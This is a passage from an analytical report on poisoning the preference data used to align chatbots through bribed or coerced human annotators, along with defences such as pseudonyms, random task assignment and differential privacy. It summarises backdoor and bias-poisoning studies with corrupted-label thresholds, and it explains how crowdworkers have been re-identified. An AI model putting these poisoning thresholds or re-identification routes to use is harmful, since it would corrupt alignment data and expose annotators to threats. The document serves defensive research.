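Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same Anthropic comparisons and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They needed to corrupt 4 to 5 per cent of the comparisons when they picked them at random, much as Rando and Tramèr had, but only 0.5 per cent when they picked the ones that would influence the model most. They asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 averaged 3.42 with the most influential 0.5 per cent of labels corrupted, 3.43 with a random 4 per cent corrupted, and only 2.26 with a random 0.5 per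 cent corrupted.

Sanderson and colleagues also found DPO easier to corrupt than reinforcement learning, and needed fewer random labels than the other group. On their smallest model, corrupting 1.5 per cent of the comparisons produced harmful answers to 93 per cent of the test prompts with the trigger, and corrupting 2 per cent produced harmful answers to all of them. If they also corrupted 0.5 per cent of the sample refusals, 1 per cent of the comparisons was enough. The two groups used different models and triggers, and Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful answers by hand instead of using GPT-4 ratings. These differences may explain why the other group needed more than twice as many labels.

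The 0.5 per cent figure depends on knowledge that annotators don't have. Pathmanathan and colleagues found the most influential comparisons by first training a model on the complete, uncorrupted dataset. An annotator sees one task at a time and has to answer before the dataset is finished. Practising on a public model would not help much, because the influential comparisons differed from model to model. Mistral and Gemma had 22 per cent of their top comparisons in common, and Llama 2's hardly overlapped with those of either model.

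An attacker who uses a trigger needs to corrupt far fewer labels. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to corrupt 25 per cent of the labels, even when they selected them carefully, to match the effect of corrupting 50 per cent at random. Triggers probably help because honest annotators never use them, so every comparison that contains the trigger supports the attacker's aim. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar prompts offset some of the attacker's influence.

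### Smaller favours

A company that wants a model to praise its products needs a bias that ordinary users will encounter, but only on that subject. A backdoor that only works when someone types a secret phrase would not help it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied such targeted biases in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, and named paying off annotators as one way to create them. They modeled the attacker's budget as a limit on the number of labels he could reverse.

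The main test on language models was an attempt to make a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, prefer a particular answer it would otherwise have scored lowest. The dataset had 30,000 comparisons, and reversing 0.3 per cent of them, or about 90, succeeded almost every time. A second test used corrupted reward models to train a chatbot, with a different target answer picked at random. With 1 per cent of the labels reversed, the chatbot gave the target answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent before the attack.

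These numbers are low partly because the dataset covers a limited set of prompts and contains many nearly identical answers, so many comparisons were close to the one that mattered. Wu and colleagues also ran the language-model tests only once because of the cost. Their other results varied a lot. On Amazon product-rating data, reversing 1 per cent of the comparisons promoted the chosen item 60 to 70 per cent of the time. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, reversing 10 per cent succeeded only about half the time.

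An attacker may also want a change that users would hardly notice. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot's answers longer, since many companies charge by the length of the output. They used LLaMA-7B and reversed 5 per cent of the labels in a dataset of comparisons about safety. Their method, RankPoison, searched the whole dataset for labels whose reversal would lengthen answers without making the chatbot noticeably less safe. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and was longer than the uncorrupted chatbot's answer on 73 per cent of test prompts.

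Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder attack, reversing a random selection of the comparisons in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer. This is close to what a bribed annotator could do by choosing the longer answer whenever possible. It was less effective than RankPoison, producing longer answers on 57 per cent of prompts. It was also easier to notice, because the share of harmful answers rose from 7 to 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under RankPoison. A briber who can give only simple instructions should therefore expect a weaker effect and more side effects.

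*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 20 models under similar attacks, including ones that made a chatbot mention a particular company or politician. The effect grew with the share of corrupted data, and larger models were not reliably harder to corrupt. To promote a name, the researchers wrote it into the answers. An annotator who chooses between two finished answers can't do that and has to wait for an answer that already mentions the name.

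### The smallest number of labels that could work

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) examines how few labels an attacker would need to reverse in principle. Different sets of reversed labels can produce the same reward model. A reward model represents each answer by a few thousand numbers, called features. If a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, many of the comparisons are partly redundant, and an attacker can look for a smaller set of reversals with the same effect.

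They tested this by starting with the 5 per cent of labels that RankPoison reverses and removing the reversals they didn't need. On a set of 160,800 Anthropic comparisons, this cut the number of reversals by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the number fell from 8,000 to about 5,600. The attack also became weaker, making the chatbot's answers 87 per cent longer than normal instead of 108 per cent. The number of reversals fell by 8 to 13 per cent on a set of 73,907 comparisons, and did not fall on a small set of 3,820.

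A reduction of this size would not determine whether bribery is practical. It also requires the attacker to see all the labelled data before choosing which labels to change.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a lower limit for a simplified version of DPO. If F is the number of labels that the attacker reverses, he can reach his target exactly only if

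F ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly training on the honest labels would pull a model away from the one the attacker wants, and β is a setting that scales the effect of each label. Reversing one label can cancel at most 2β of that pull, so the attacker must reverse at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels. If ‖g‖ is 100 and β is 0.1, for example, the attacker must reverse at least 500, and even that may not be enough. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed, for example when each comparison has little effect and the comparisons push the model in very different directions.

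The pull adds up over all the comparisons in the dataset, so doubling the amount of similar honest data roughly doubles the number of labels an attacker must reverse. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result with the same pattern for attackers who add comparisons instead of changing them. This pattern, together with Rando and Tramèr's test of two passes through the data, is a reason to apply the percentages, not the raw counts, to larger datasets.

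The theory covers models in which reversing a label always has the same effect on training, but in a full language model the effect changes as training proceeds. The experiments in the paper are also small, with 7 reversed labels among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401, and Yang and colleagues chose targets that they knew those reversals could reach. The experiments show that the algorithms can find the right labels to reverse, but they give little indication of how many labels a real attack on a chatbot would take.

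### What a bribed annotator lacks

The lowest figures mostly come from attackers who could search the whole dataset and often also had access to a model trained on it. This is true of RankPoison, the 0.5 per cent result for DPO, and both attempts to find the smallest set of labels. An insider at the developer might have that access, but a bribed annotator has only the tasks on his screen and any leaked project files the briber can give him.

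Wu and colleagues tested attackers who saw only part of the data, and the success rate fell fairly slowly as attackers saw less. They ran these tests in simulated robot control and video games, so it is unclear whether the same holds for language. If it does, someone who had bribed several annotators could benefit from collecting their tasks and telling each of them which labels to change.

The experiments that changed labels at random are a better guide to what a bribed annotator could do. Planting a backdoor under DPO required changing about 1.5 to 5 per cent of the comparisons. Under reinforcement learning, it either required changing about 5 per cent or did not work unless the attacker also corrupted the sample answers. Adding a new trigger also requires an annotator who can write prompts. If the developer supplies the prompts, a briber would have to use a feature that already occurs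 in them as the trigger, or do without one.

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked image generators by corrupting 2 per cent of the preference data. They acknowledged that access to the annotation workforce was a premise, "not a verifiable fact", and considered direct control of the labels unrealistic in crowdsourced work. In their main attack, the attacker instead submits specially altered pictures, which honest annotators prefer because they look better. An attacker who can supply the material being compared may therefore not need to bribe anyone.

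### From labels to people

If all annotators do the same amount of work, the number of people to bribe is

people = s × n / f

where s is the share of all labels that the attacker must corrupt, n is the number of annotators, and f is the fraction of his own labels that each bribed annotator corrupts. The table applies this to the roughly 42,500 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used, for annotators who corrupt everything they touch (f = 1), with results rounded up to whole people.

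| Share of labels | Number of labels | People needed out of 40 | People needed out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 212 | 1 | 10 |
| 2% | 850 | 1 | 40 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2 | 100 |
| 25% | 10,630 | 10 | 500 |

If 40 annotators share the work, each makes more than 1,000 comparisons, and two of them could supply the 5 per cent of poisoned labels that Rando and Tramèr call "likely impractical". If 2,000 annotators share it, each makes about 21 comparisons, and the same attack requires a hundred people.

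The number of people matters more than the total cost of the bribes, because anyone the briber approaches might report him. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports him is about 10 per cent when he approaches two people and over 99 per cent when he approaches a hundred. He would also have to approach more people than he needs, since some would refuse.

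An annotator who corrupts every label is easy to catch. If each corrupts only one label in five to avoid attention, the 5 per cent attack requires 10 of 40 annotators, or 500 of 2,000. The estimates assume that each comparison goes to one annotator. Collecting several votes on each would raise the number of people needed.

Published accounts of early projects describe workforces closer to 40 labelers than to 2,000. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, so one dishonest ranking could corrupt many comparisons.

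Anthropic recruited more widely, but fewer than 30 trusted workers on Mechanical Turk produced about 80 per cent of its main dataset, according to Bai, Jones and colleagues in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Rando and Tramèr's comparisons come from this dataset. If the work was equally concentrated in the part they used, the trusted workers made more than 1,100 of the comparisons each on average, and two of them could have supplied the whole 5 per cent.

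When the work is divided this unevenly, it matters a great deal whom the briber finds. Someone outside the core group might have contributed only a few dozen labels. A list showing which workers are most productive or best rated, like the spreadsheets that Scale AI left open, would let him avoid bribing such people.

Current projects may be larger. Cox described hundreds of contractors rating ChatGPT's answers in 2026. If 300 people shared such work equally, any 15 of them would produce 5 per cent of the labels. But nobody outside the company knows how evenly the contractors share the work, or how much their ratings count in training.

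An attacker who wants to bias a model on a single subject may need to corrupt few labels but still have to bribe many annotators. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 42,500 comparisons concern a certain drug company, and that an attacker without a trigger must corrupt a quarter of those, or about 106 labels. The quarter is borrowed from the DPO experiments on general harmfulness, and nobody has established the right figure for one subject. If the vendor hands out tasks at random, the attacker can't know who will receive the drug comparisons. To corrupt a quarter of them, he has to bribe about a quarter of all the annotators, which is ten out of 40 or 500 out of 2,000.

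If the vendor sends every question about medicine to the same ten doctors, an attacker would need only three of them. Developers have good reason to use specialists, who judge difficult questions better, but relying on them makes it much more valuable for an attacker to know who labels a given subject. The same applies to rare languages, which few annotators speak.

### How far the results apply to current models

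These researchers changed records in a file rather than bribing anyone, and their simulated annotators followed every instruction. Real annotators might forget the instruction, misunderstand it, or take the money and label honestly. If half of them failed to follow the instruction, the briber would need to bribe twice as many people.

Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer did not check for dishonest labels, which makes the attack look easier than it would be against one that did. Other simplifications could make it look either easier or harder than it is. They used answers that Anthropic had collected from its own models years earlier, whereas developers now collect comparisons in batches from the model they are training. A backdoor that the model learns weakly from one batch could grow stronger in the next, because the bribed annotator would see more of the answers he wants and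 could reward them. It could also disappear if the briber lost his annotators between batches.

The models tested are small and old by current standards. Rando and Tramèr saw no sign that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was better protected than the 7-billion-parameter version, but said they would need larger models to be sure. Sanderson and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the combined attack under reinforcement learning, since only the smallest resisted it. It is hard to apply either result to commercial models, because their developers disclose little about their size or training.

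The shift to AI feedback also changes the share of human labels an attacker would need to corrupt. If people supply only a tenth of the comparisons and an AI judge supplies the rest, an attacker who needs 5 per cent of the total would have to corrupt half of the human comparisons. That makes bribery much harder, unless the developer trained the AI judge on those same people's choices.

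## How easily annotators can be identified, and ways to hide them

An attacker who needs three of ten doctors, or two of 40 general annotators, first has to find out who they are. Leaked vendor files would identify them, but he may not need the files, because annotators also leave traces in published datasets, on public websites and in what they write. A developer can remove many of these traces, but someone always has to know who the annotators are to pay them.

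### Four kinds of anonymity

Anonymity from the public means outsiders can't find annotators by searching the web or downloading data. It blocks bribes and threats from anyone without a source inside the project, which probably includes most companies and individuals who want a model to favour them. It does not stop an attacker who hacks the vendor or pays one of its staff.

Anonymity from the developer means that the developer receives labels under codes and never learns the annotators' names. Someone who breaks into its systems, or an employee who wants to sell a list of annotators, then has no names to take. Anonymity also protects annotators from the developer, for example if they have complained publicly about a project.

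Hiding annotators' identities from the vendor would have protected the people whose details hackers took from Mercor, but this is the hardest kind of anonymity to arrange. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for Mechanical Turk, workers in the United States had to give their tax status, name and permanent address before they could start, and Amazon turned away anyone whose identity it could not verify. A vendor can still limit what its staff see, so that those who pay a worker can't see what she labels and those who assign tasks can't see her name.

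If annotators don't know each other's identities, it is harder for a current or former annotator to recruit others, as the former Amazon support worker in Hyderabad did when he bribed his old colleagues. A bribed annotator can also give away fewer names. But annotators lose the help of their colleagues. Google researchers offered a shared chatroom for support to the people who rated abusive comments for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). A chatroom with code names would keep much of this benefit, provided that people didn't exchange contact details.

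### Mechanical Turk worker codes

Mechanical Turk identified each worker to clients by a 14-character code instead of a name. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) showed that this often did not make workers anonymous, although most people had assumed it did.

Amazon also used each worker's code for everything else that person did on its sites. UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013) explains that anyone could type a worker's code into a search engine and often find product reviews and wish lists, and sometimes a name and photograph. Rob Miller, a member of the team, found a public profile with his own full name.

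The Verge's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers not as anonymous as they think* reports an estimate that half of Mechanical Turk's 500,000 workers had public Amazon profiles and that about 30 per cent listed a first and last name. That is about 150,000 people if the 30 per cent is of all workers, or 75,000 if it is of those with profiles. In a survey of 1,000 workers, 80 per cent either thought that clients couldn't see their real names or were unsure.

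An attacker needed a worker's code before he could search for it. Every client received the codes of the workers who did its tasks, and some researchers published them. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdwork, cites a 2015 study with a figure that ranked its workers and identified them by code. A briber could use such a ranking much as he could use Scale AI's spreadsheets.

Lease reported the problem to Amazon, whose staff said they were unlikely to break the link and would probably do more to educate workers instead. In a message to an academic mailing list, *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (Lease, 2013), he asked researchers to stop posting worker codes online. In January 2016, the company TurkPrime, later called CloudResearch, introduced a partial fix by encrypting the codes in researchers' downloaded files.

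It is unclear how well the search worked in later years. Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance* (2020) warned that the code still appeared in the web address of a worker's Amazon profile. In *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, the blogger psadil searched for his own code and found nothing, but he had only recently joined. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) repeated the warning without retesting it. Of the 148 workers they surveyed, 51 per cent said they knew about the codes but had not changed their behaviour. In July 2026 Amazon was still telling workers that their Mechanical Turk accounts were associated with their Amazon.com accounts.

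Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* reported that Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close the platform on 30 September. The closure doesn't remove worker codes from papers and datasets that researchers have already published. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) says that some of the people who did AI training tasks on the platform have moved to newer vendors. Those vendors could make the same mistake of using one code both for labelling and for anything the public can see.

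### Identifying workers by surveying them

In *Exposing and Mitigating Privacy Loss in Crowdsourced Survey Platforms*, Kandappu, Sivaraman and colleagues (2013) identified workers without using their Amazon profiles. They posted three surveys on Mechanical Turk over several days, so that workers were unlikely to realise the same people had written them. They asked for star sign and day and month of birth in the first, about astrology, gender and year of birth in the second, about online match-making, and a zip code in the third, about mobile phone coverage.

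In the experiment, which cost less than $30, the researchers could link each worker's answers across surveys because Mechanical Turk reported the same code for that worker each time. A full date of birth, gender and zip code are often enough to identify one person, and 72 of the 400 workers had given enough information to be identified. A fourth, supposedly anonymous survey asked about smoking and coughing, and from the answers the researchers could infer the respiratory health of 18 of the 72.

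Someone looking for annotators could replace the questions about coughing with questions about recent work on chatbots. He could also post a confusing task and wait for complaints, because Amazon gave clients the names and email addresses of workers who contacted them through its form. Or he could pay other workers to search for him. In *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work*, Xia, Wang and colleagues describe Mechanical Turk tasks that asked workers to find personal information about other people.

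Xia and colleagues also surveyed 435 Mechanical Turk workers in 2016 about their own privacy. Some reported phishing, profiling and stalking. The fear of being targeted by terrorists apparently came up only once, and the researchers dropped it from their list of themes. Ordinary crowdworkers seem to have worried much more about scams than about threats like those that moderators of Ethiopian posts later described, though few of them would have been judging material that an armed group cared about.

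### Traces in datasets, text and job profiles

Researchers often publish a code for each annotator to study why people disagree. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) draws on eight public datasets that record which annotator labelled which item. None gives names, but one records whether the annotator is a Muslim immigrant, and another gives fuller demographic details. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) describes a dataset of judgments about faces, published with the age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity of each annotator, who consented to this. The researchers replaced the annotators' Mechanical Turk codes with random ones. An attacker can't find an annotator by searching for a random code online, but can still use the personal details.

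Some of these details would also be useful for coercion. Goyal and colleagues sorted American annotators into an African American group, an LGBTQ group and a group who were neither, and planned to publish the labels. Someone who identified a member of the LGBTQ group might learn something she had not told her family or employer. An immigrant without secure legal status would have a similar reason to fear a stranger finding out.

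Annotators who write their own prompts may also reveal themselves through their writing style. *Kinsey Reporter* (2016), an app for anonymous reports about sexual behaviour, allowed only multiple-choice answers for this reason. Its designers warned that text analysis could suggest a person's age and gender, link several reports by the same author, and possibly match them to social media accounts.

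The Anthropic comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used are public and include the messages that workers typed, but not the workers' codes. Because a small core of workers produced most of the larger dataset, an attacker would have a lot of text from each of them to compare. A briber could also check that an annotator had obeyed by looking for a phrase they had agreed on in advance. A developer can reduce these risks by having a model reword the prompts before release, but researchers then can't see exactly what the annotators wrote.

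Bribers could also look for annotators on worker forums. Huang and colleagues studied posts on a Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk workers and quoted several with the workers' usernames. A briber could read the same forum to see who is angry about pay, then check whether they use the same username elsewhere. But workers also use forums to warn one another about dishonest clients, so a vendor that banned forum use would make its workers easier to deceive.

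Annotators who say on LinkedIn that they rate answers for a named chatbot save an attacker most of the effort of identifying them. They have good reason to list the job, since the work is often temporary and they need to find the next one. It is unclear how many annotators do this. Vendors could offer references that describe workers' skills without naming the client, which would give them something else to show employers.

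### From 500 people to one

Suppose a vendor publishes labels from 500 annotators without their names, but with each person's country, age band and profession. (The numbers are invented.) An outsider who cares about medicines looks through the records and finds that 40 annotators live in Kenya, nine of those 40 are between 35 and 44, and one of the nine is a pharmacist.

The outsider can't name her from this alone, since Kenya has many pharmacists of that age. But if only one of them mentions the vendor on LinkedIn, he has probably found her, and he can read every label under her code. Linking a pseudonymous record to a named person is called re-identification.

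K-anonymity measures how well a dataset protects people from being identified. A dataset is k-anonymous if at least k people share each combination of identifying details that appears in it, so k is the size of the smallest group. Here one combination belongs to a single person, so k is 1, even if 50 people share every other combination.

The vendor can raise k by publishing less precise details. It might give the pharmacist's region as East Africa, her age as 30 to 49, and her profession as health worker. If six annotators now fit that description, and no other combination has fewer than six, k is 6. The outsider then has at best a one-in-six chance of guessing which record is hers, unless he knows something else about her.

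This protects her labels better than it protects her from a bribe. A briber who wants to influence answers about medicine doesn't need to know which of the six is the pharmacist if he can find and write to all of them. If each approach carries a 5 per cent chance of being reported, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the six reports him is about 26 per cent. Preventing bribery therefore depends more on whether an outsider can connect the group to real people than on whether k is 1 or 6.

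Annotators from small minorities are especially easy to identify. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) reports a voluntary survey of annotators in which 0.7 per cent identified as non-binary and 2.1 per cent as Native American. A pool of 500 with the same proportions would include three or four non-binary people and about ten Native Americans. Publishing the percentages reveals little about any one person, but if a dataset attached gender, ethnicity and age to each person's labels, some people could be the only ones with their combination of traits.

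Some workers protect themselves by lying about themselves. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52 per cent said that questions about age would make them answer untruthfully, and 42 per cent said the same about gender. Others lie to get work. Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that as many as 80 per cent of participants in a Mechanical Turk study misrepresented themselves to qualify. False details could send a briber to the wrong person, but they also mislead a developer that wants to know whose opinions it has collected.

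### Separating names from labels

A vendor can start by replacing each annotator's name with a pseudonym, which is a random code, and recording the names and codes in a table called the key. Labels carry only the code. Someone who does not handle labels, such as a separate payments company, encrypts and stores the key. On payday the vendor tells the payments company how much it owes to each code, and the company uses the key to pay the right people.

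The codes must be random or depend on a secret. If a vendor makes them by running email addresses through a hash function (a public formula that turns text into a meaningless-looking string), an attacker with a list of possible addresses can hash each one and look for matches.

CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a commercial version that shows researchers an encrypted code in place of each worker's Amazon ID. Researchers can still use the code to pay workers or exclude them from later studies, but neither they nor readers of the published data see the Amazon ID. CloudResearch can still connect the two, so workers have to trust it to keep the link safe.

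Pseudonyms, unlike complete anonymity, let a developer remove a bribed annotator's labels. The developer can delete everything under a suspicious code without learning the person's name. If a tip-off names a worker instead, whoever holds the key linking names to codes can look up his code. *Kinsey Reporter* had no way of telling users apart, so its designers could not ban one who submitted false reports. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting datasets, includes an example in which the researchers cannot connect answers to the people who gave them, so no annotator can withdraw her data later. A developer with such a system could not remove a bribed annotator's labels either.

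The vendor should also change the codes between projects. Kandappu and colleagues could combine their surveys only because each worker's code stayed the same. With a new code for each project, someone who steals the data from two projects can't easily tell who worked on both, although personal details or writing style might still identify some people. But the developer can no longer see an annotator's long-term record, which it may want when choosing whom to trust. The key holder can partly make up for this by passing on a simple quality grade.

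Deleting recruitment data limits what a thief can take. Once a vendor has hired someone, it has little need to keep the interview recording or passport scan. It may have to keep tax and payment records for years, but those don't need to show which projects a person worked on. A short note that the vendor checked the person's identity may be enough if the check is later disputed.

Collecting fewer personal details helps too, and does not always make the data less useful. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) presents a way to predict how annotators will rate offensive text without a code that links each person's ratings. Questions about people's online preferences were very useful for this, and they are less intrusive than questions about, say, sexual orientation. To check whether a group of annotators is representative, a developer could ask for demographics in a separate survey and publish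 only the totals.

### Hiding who labels a subject

With random task assignment, an attacker may know exactly who the annotators are and still not know whom to bribe. When an annotator asks for work, the system picks a task at random from everything that needs doing. The annotator can't browse the tasks, ask for a particular subject, or keep skipping tasks until the right one appears. Mechanical Turk let workers choose from a list of available tasks, so a bribed worker could have searched for the subject he had been paid to influence.

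In the earlier case, 1 per cent of the 42,500 comparisons concern a certain drug company. If 500 annotators share the work equally, each makes 85 comparisons and sees on average less than one about the company. A briber who pays one annotator chosen at random therefore has about a 43 per cent chance (0.99^85) of paying someone who sees none.

Developers can't do this as fully when a subject needs specialists. *From Task Tuning to Task Assignment in Privacy-Preserving Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) points out that platforms for skilled work rely heavily on detailed worker profiles. But a developer can enlarge the group of specialists. If it divides medical questions at random among 60 doctors instead of ten, someone who wants a quarter of the answers has to bribe 15 doctors instead of three. The developer would then have to recruit and check more doctors, each doing less of the work.

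Random assignment hides only which tasks an annotator will get in the future. An annotator who has already seen a question about the drug company can tell someone about it. A briber can also pay many annotators to follow a rule whenever the subject comes up.

Hiding the client's name makes it harder to target one developer's annotators, though an annotator may still guess the client from the chatbot's style or the instructions. Hiding the name also helps impostors, since a worker who never knows who the client is can't easily tell a real project from a fake one. Dynamo's *Guidelines for Academic Requesters* ask researchers who use Mechanical Turk to identify themselves clearly so that workers can hold them accountable. Xia and colleagues similarly recommended that requesters identify themselves in every task.

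Secrecy can also make the labels worse. Huang and colleagues asked workers what information would have helped them with confusing questions about sentiment or other subjective matters. Sixty-nine per cent wanted to know the purpose of the question, and 35 per cent wanted to know which platform would use the answers. A developer could explain the purpose without giving its name. But some workers object to the secrecy itself, and explaining the purpose would not satisfy them.

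### Adding noise to released labels

A developer that wants to publish preference data can also change some of the labels at random, so that nobody can be sure what a particular annotator chose. Differential privacy is a way of measuring how much protection this gives. A method M of releasing data is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one label, and any set S of possible releases,

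P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

This means changing one label can't make any result much more or less likely. If ε (epsilon) is 0, the label has no effect on the release, which is perfectly private but useless. If ε is 1, changing the label can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

For a choice between two answers, the simplest method keeps each label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and reverses it otherwise. At ε = 1, it keeps about 73 per cent of labels. An outsider who sees an annotator's label recorded as A can't rule out that she chose B.

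This reduces accuracy a good deal. Suppose that 73 of 100 annotators really prefer A. After the reversals, about 61 appear to prefer it, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn a gap of about 0.43 between the two scores instead of 1. Researchers who know how often the method reverses labels can correct for this on average, but they would need nearly six times as many labels to estimate the original split as precisely.

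The protection also weakens when an annotator has many labels under the same code. Suppose one annotator always favours a certain company in 100 comparisons, while an honest colleague favours it half the time. At ε = 1, the released data would show the first favouring it about 73 times and the second about 50, a large enough difference to tell them apart easily. Limiting the annotator's whole record to a total ε of 1 would, by simple accounting, allow only 0.01 per label. The method would then leave barely more than half of the labels unchanged, making the data close to random. If researchers can manage without the codes, it is usually better to leave them out of the release.

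Kandappu and colleagues built an app, Loki, that added noise to answers on the user's phone, so that even the people running the survey never saw the true answers. They tested it on 131 students who rated lecturers, and let each student choose how much noise to add. Fifty-one chose the medium setting and 30 the highest. The app estimated one lecturer's average rating at 4.72 out of 5, close to his 4.61 in the university's own surveys. Estimates were less accurate for settings that few students had chosen, especially the noisier ones. The method works for ratings and could be extended to multiple-choice questions, but not to free text.

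A developer would probably not want annotators' devices to add noise in this way. It would have to train on the altered labels, and dishonest annotators would be harder to catch because honest ones would also appear to get many gold questions wrong. If the developer adds noise only to the copy it publishes, it can train on the accurate labels, and only outside researchers have to work with the noisy ones. Neither method hides who the annotators are, so differential privacy does little against a briber who already has their names.

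### What developers and platforms do

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT thanks its contractors by name in the acknowledgements, which anyone could have read while those people were still working for the company. OpenAI probably meant this as a courtesy, and the contractors may have been glad of the credit. The paper also gives the nationalities of 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, including several nationalities with only one person each.

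Goyal and colleagues took more care to reduce the risk of leaking information about their annotators' identities. An outside company recruited the annotators, asked about their identities and placed them in groups, and the Google researchers received only pseudonymised labels. The annotators were anonymous to the developer, but the outside company still held a list of their names and, for some, their sexual orientation.

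Community Notes, the system X uses to add corrections to misleading posts, identifies its contributors by aliases. They are unpaid volunteers who write notes and rate one another's notes, which is similar to annotation. When Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in 2021, it showed contributors' usernames. Later that year, Twitter switched to automatically generated aliases, saying that contributors strongly preferred them, especially women and Black contributors. Twitter also hoped that aliases would make people feel freer to disagree with their own political side.

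X publishes the notes and ratings for download, with a code in place of each contributor's account name, so outsiders can check how the system reaches its decisions without knowing who took part. X can still connect the codes to accounts, and a contributor's notes may show his writing style. The public record might also help him prove how he rated a post. A company that trains models could publish a similar record with codes that change over time, but it would have to decide whether outside scrutiny was worth that risk.

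No published study seems to have tested whether anonymity protects annotators against bribery. Lease et al. and Kandappu et al. tested how easily someone could identify workers, but neither offered the workers money to change their answers. A direct test would need two similar groups of annotators, one with their identities hidden, and a team that tried to find and bribe people in both. The annotators would have to agree beforehand to a study that might deceive them, which could make them more suspicious than usual.

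Anonymity also doesn't stop annotators from coming forward. A briber who can't find any could post in a worker forum, offering to pay people who rate chatbots. This is risky for the briber, because the developer could see the post or reply to it while pretending to be an annotator.

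## What secret voting teaches about bribes and threats

Once an annotator has answered such an offer, anonymity no longer helps, because the briber knows who they are dealing with. The briber then wants evidence that the annotator made the choices that were paid for. An annotator who can prove their choices can sell them, but without proof the briber has to trust someone who has just agreed to deceive their employer.

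Vote buyers face the same problem. Officials at a polling station record who voted, but the booth hides each person's choice. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to give the same protection to people who vote on a computer at home, where many annotators also work. Their papers are about elections, so applying them to annotators is an inference.

### Votes that nobody can prove

In voting research, a receipt is anything that lets a voter prove to an outsider how she voted. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that every earlier electronic system with a publicly checkable secret ballot gave voters one. These systems let a voter trace her ballot to the final count to confirm it was there, but she could show the same trace to a vote buyer. A voting booth offers what Tuinstra and Benaloh call "plausible deniability", since a voter can later claim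 to have voted for anyone.

A voting system is receipt-free if a voter can't prove how she voted even when she wants to. This is stronger than ordinary privacy, which protects only voters who want to keep their votes secret. Jonker, Mauw and Pang (2013) explain in their survey, *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems*, that the system has to enforce secrecy rather than leave it up to the voter. A vote buyer then has to expect sellers to take his money and vote as they like.

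Receipt-freeness is hard to achieve. Later researchers showed that Tuinstra and Benaloh's own scheme still let voters prove how they voted. Jonker and colleagues recommend caution about claims that a scheme is receipt-free, because independent checks have refuted so many of them.

### Coercion resistance

A voter who can't prove how she voted may still face other threats. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, a paper by Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson first posted in 2002, describes three attacks that work against receipt-free systems. A coercer can order her not to vote, then check the list of people who did. He can order her to vote at random, which helps him if her district mostly supports his opponents. Or he can take her voting key and vote in her place.

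All three could happen to annotators. An attacker might threaten the few doctors who judge answers about his drug until they skip those questions or pick answers at random. Either would remove their honest criticism from the data, even if he never told them to favour his drug. He could also demand an annotator's password and do the labelling himself.

A system is coercion-resistant if the coercer can't tell whether the voter obeyed. Juels and colleagues define this with a game that starts with a secret coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the voter gives the attacker a fake key and votes as she wishes. If it lands tails, she gives him her real key and doesn't vote. The attacker can try out the key and look at everything the election makes public, and then he guesses how the coin fell. A second attacker plays an idealised version in which he sees only the final totals. The system is coercion-resistant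 if the difference

|P(first attacker guesses right) − P(second attacker guesses right)|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as k, the security setting that governs the length of the encryption keys, increases. In practice, threatening the voter and studying the ballots tells the attacker nothing useful beyond the published result.

Sometimes a coercer can tell from the published result alone whether a voter obeyed. If the coercer has told one person to stay at home and knows that the other hundred will all vote, a total of 101 votes means she disobeyed. No voting system can prevent this, because coercion resistance depends on the coercer being unsure what everyone else will do.

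Annotators with rare skills have the same weakness. Suppose only one person judges answers in Oromo about a rebel group, and the group orders him to favour it. If the next model is as critical of the group as the last one, the group will suspect him of disobeying. If ten people share the work and the group has threatened only one, he can blame the other nine.

### How fake credentials work

Juels and colleagues also designed a system that meets their definition. It works as follows:

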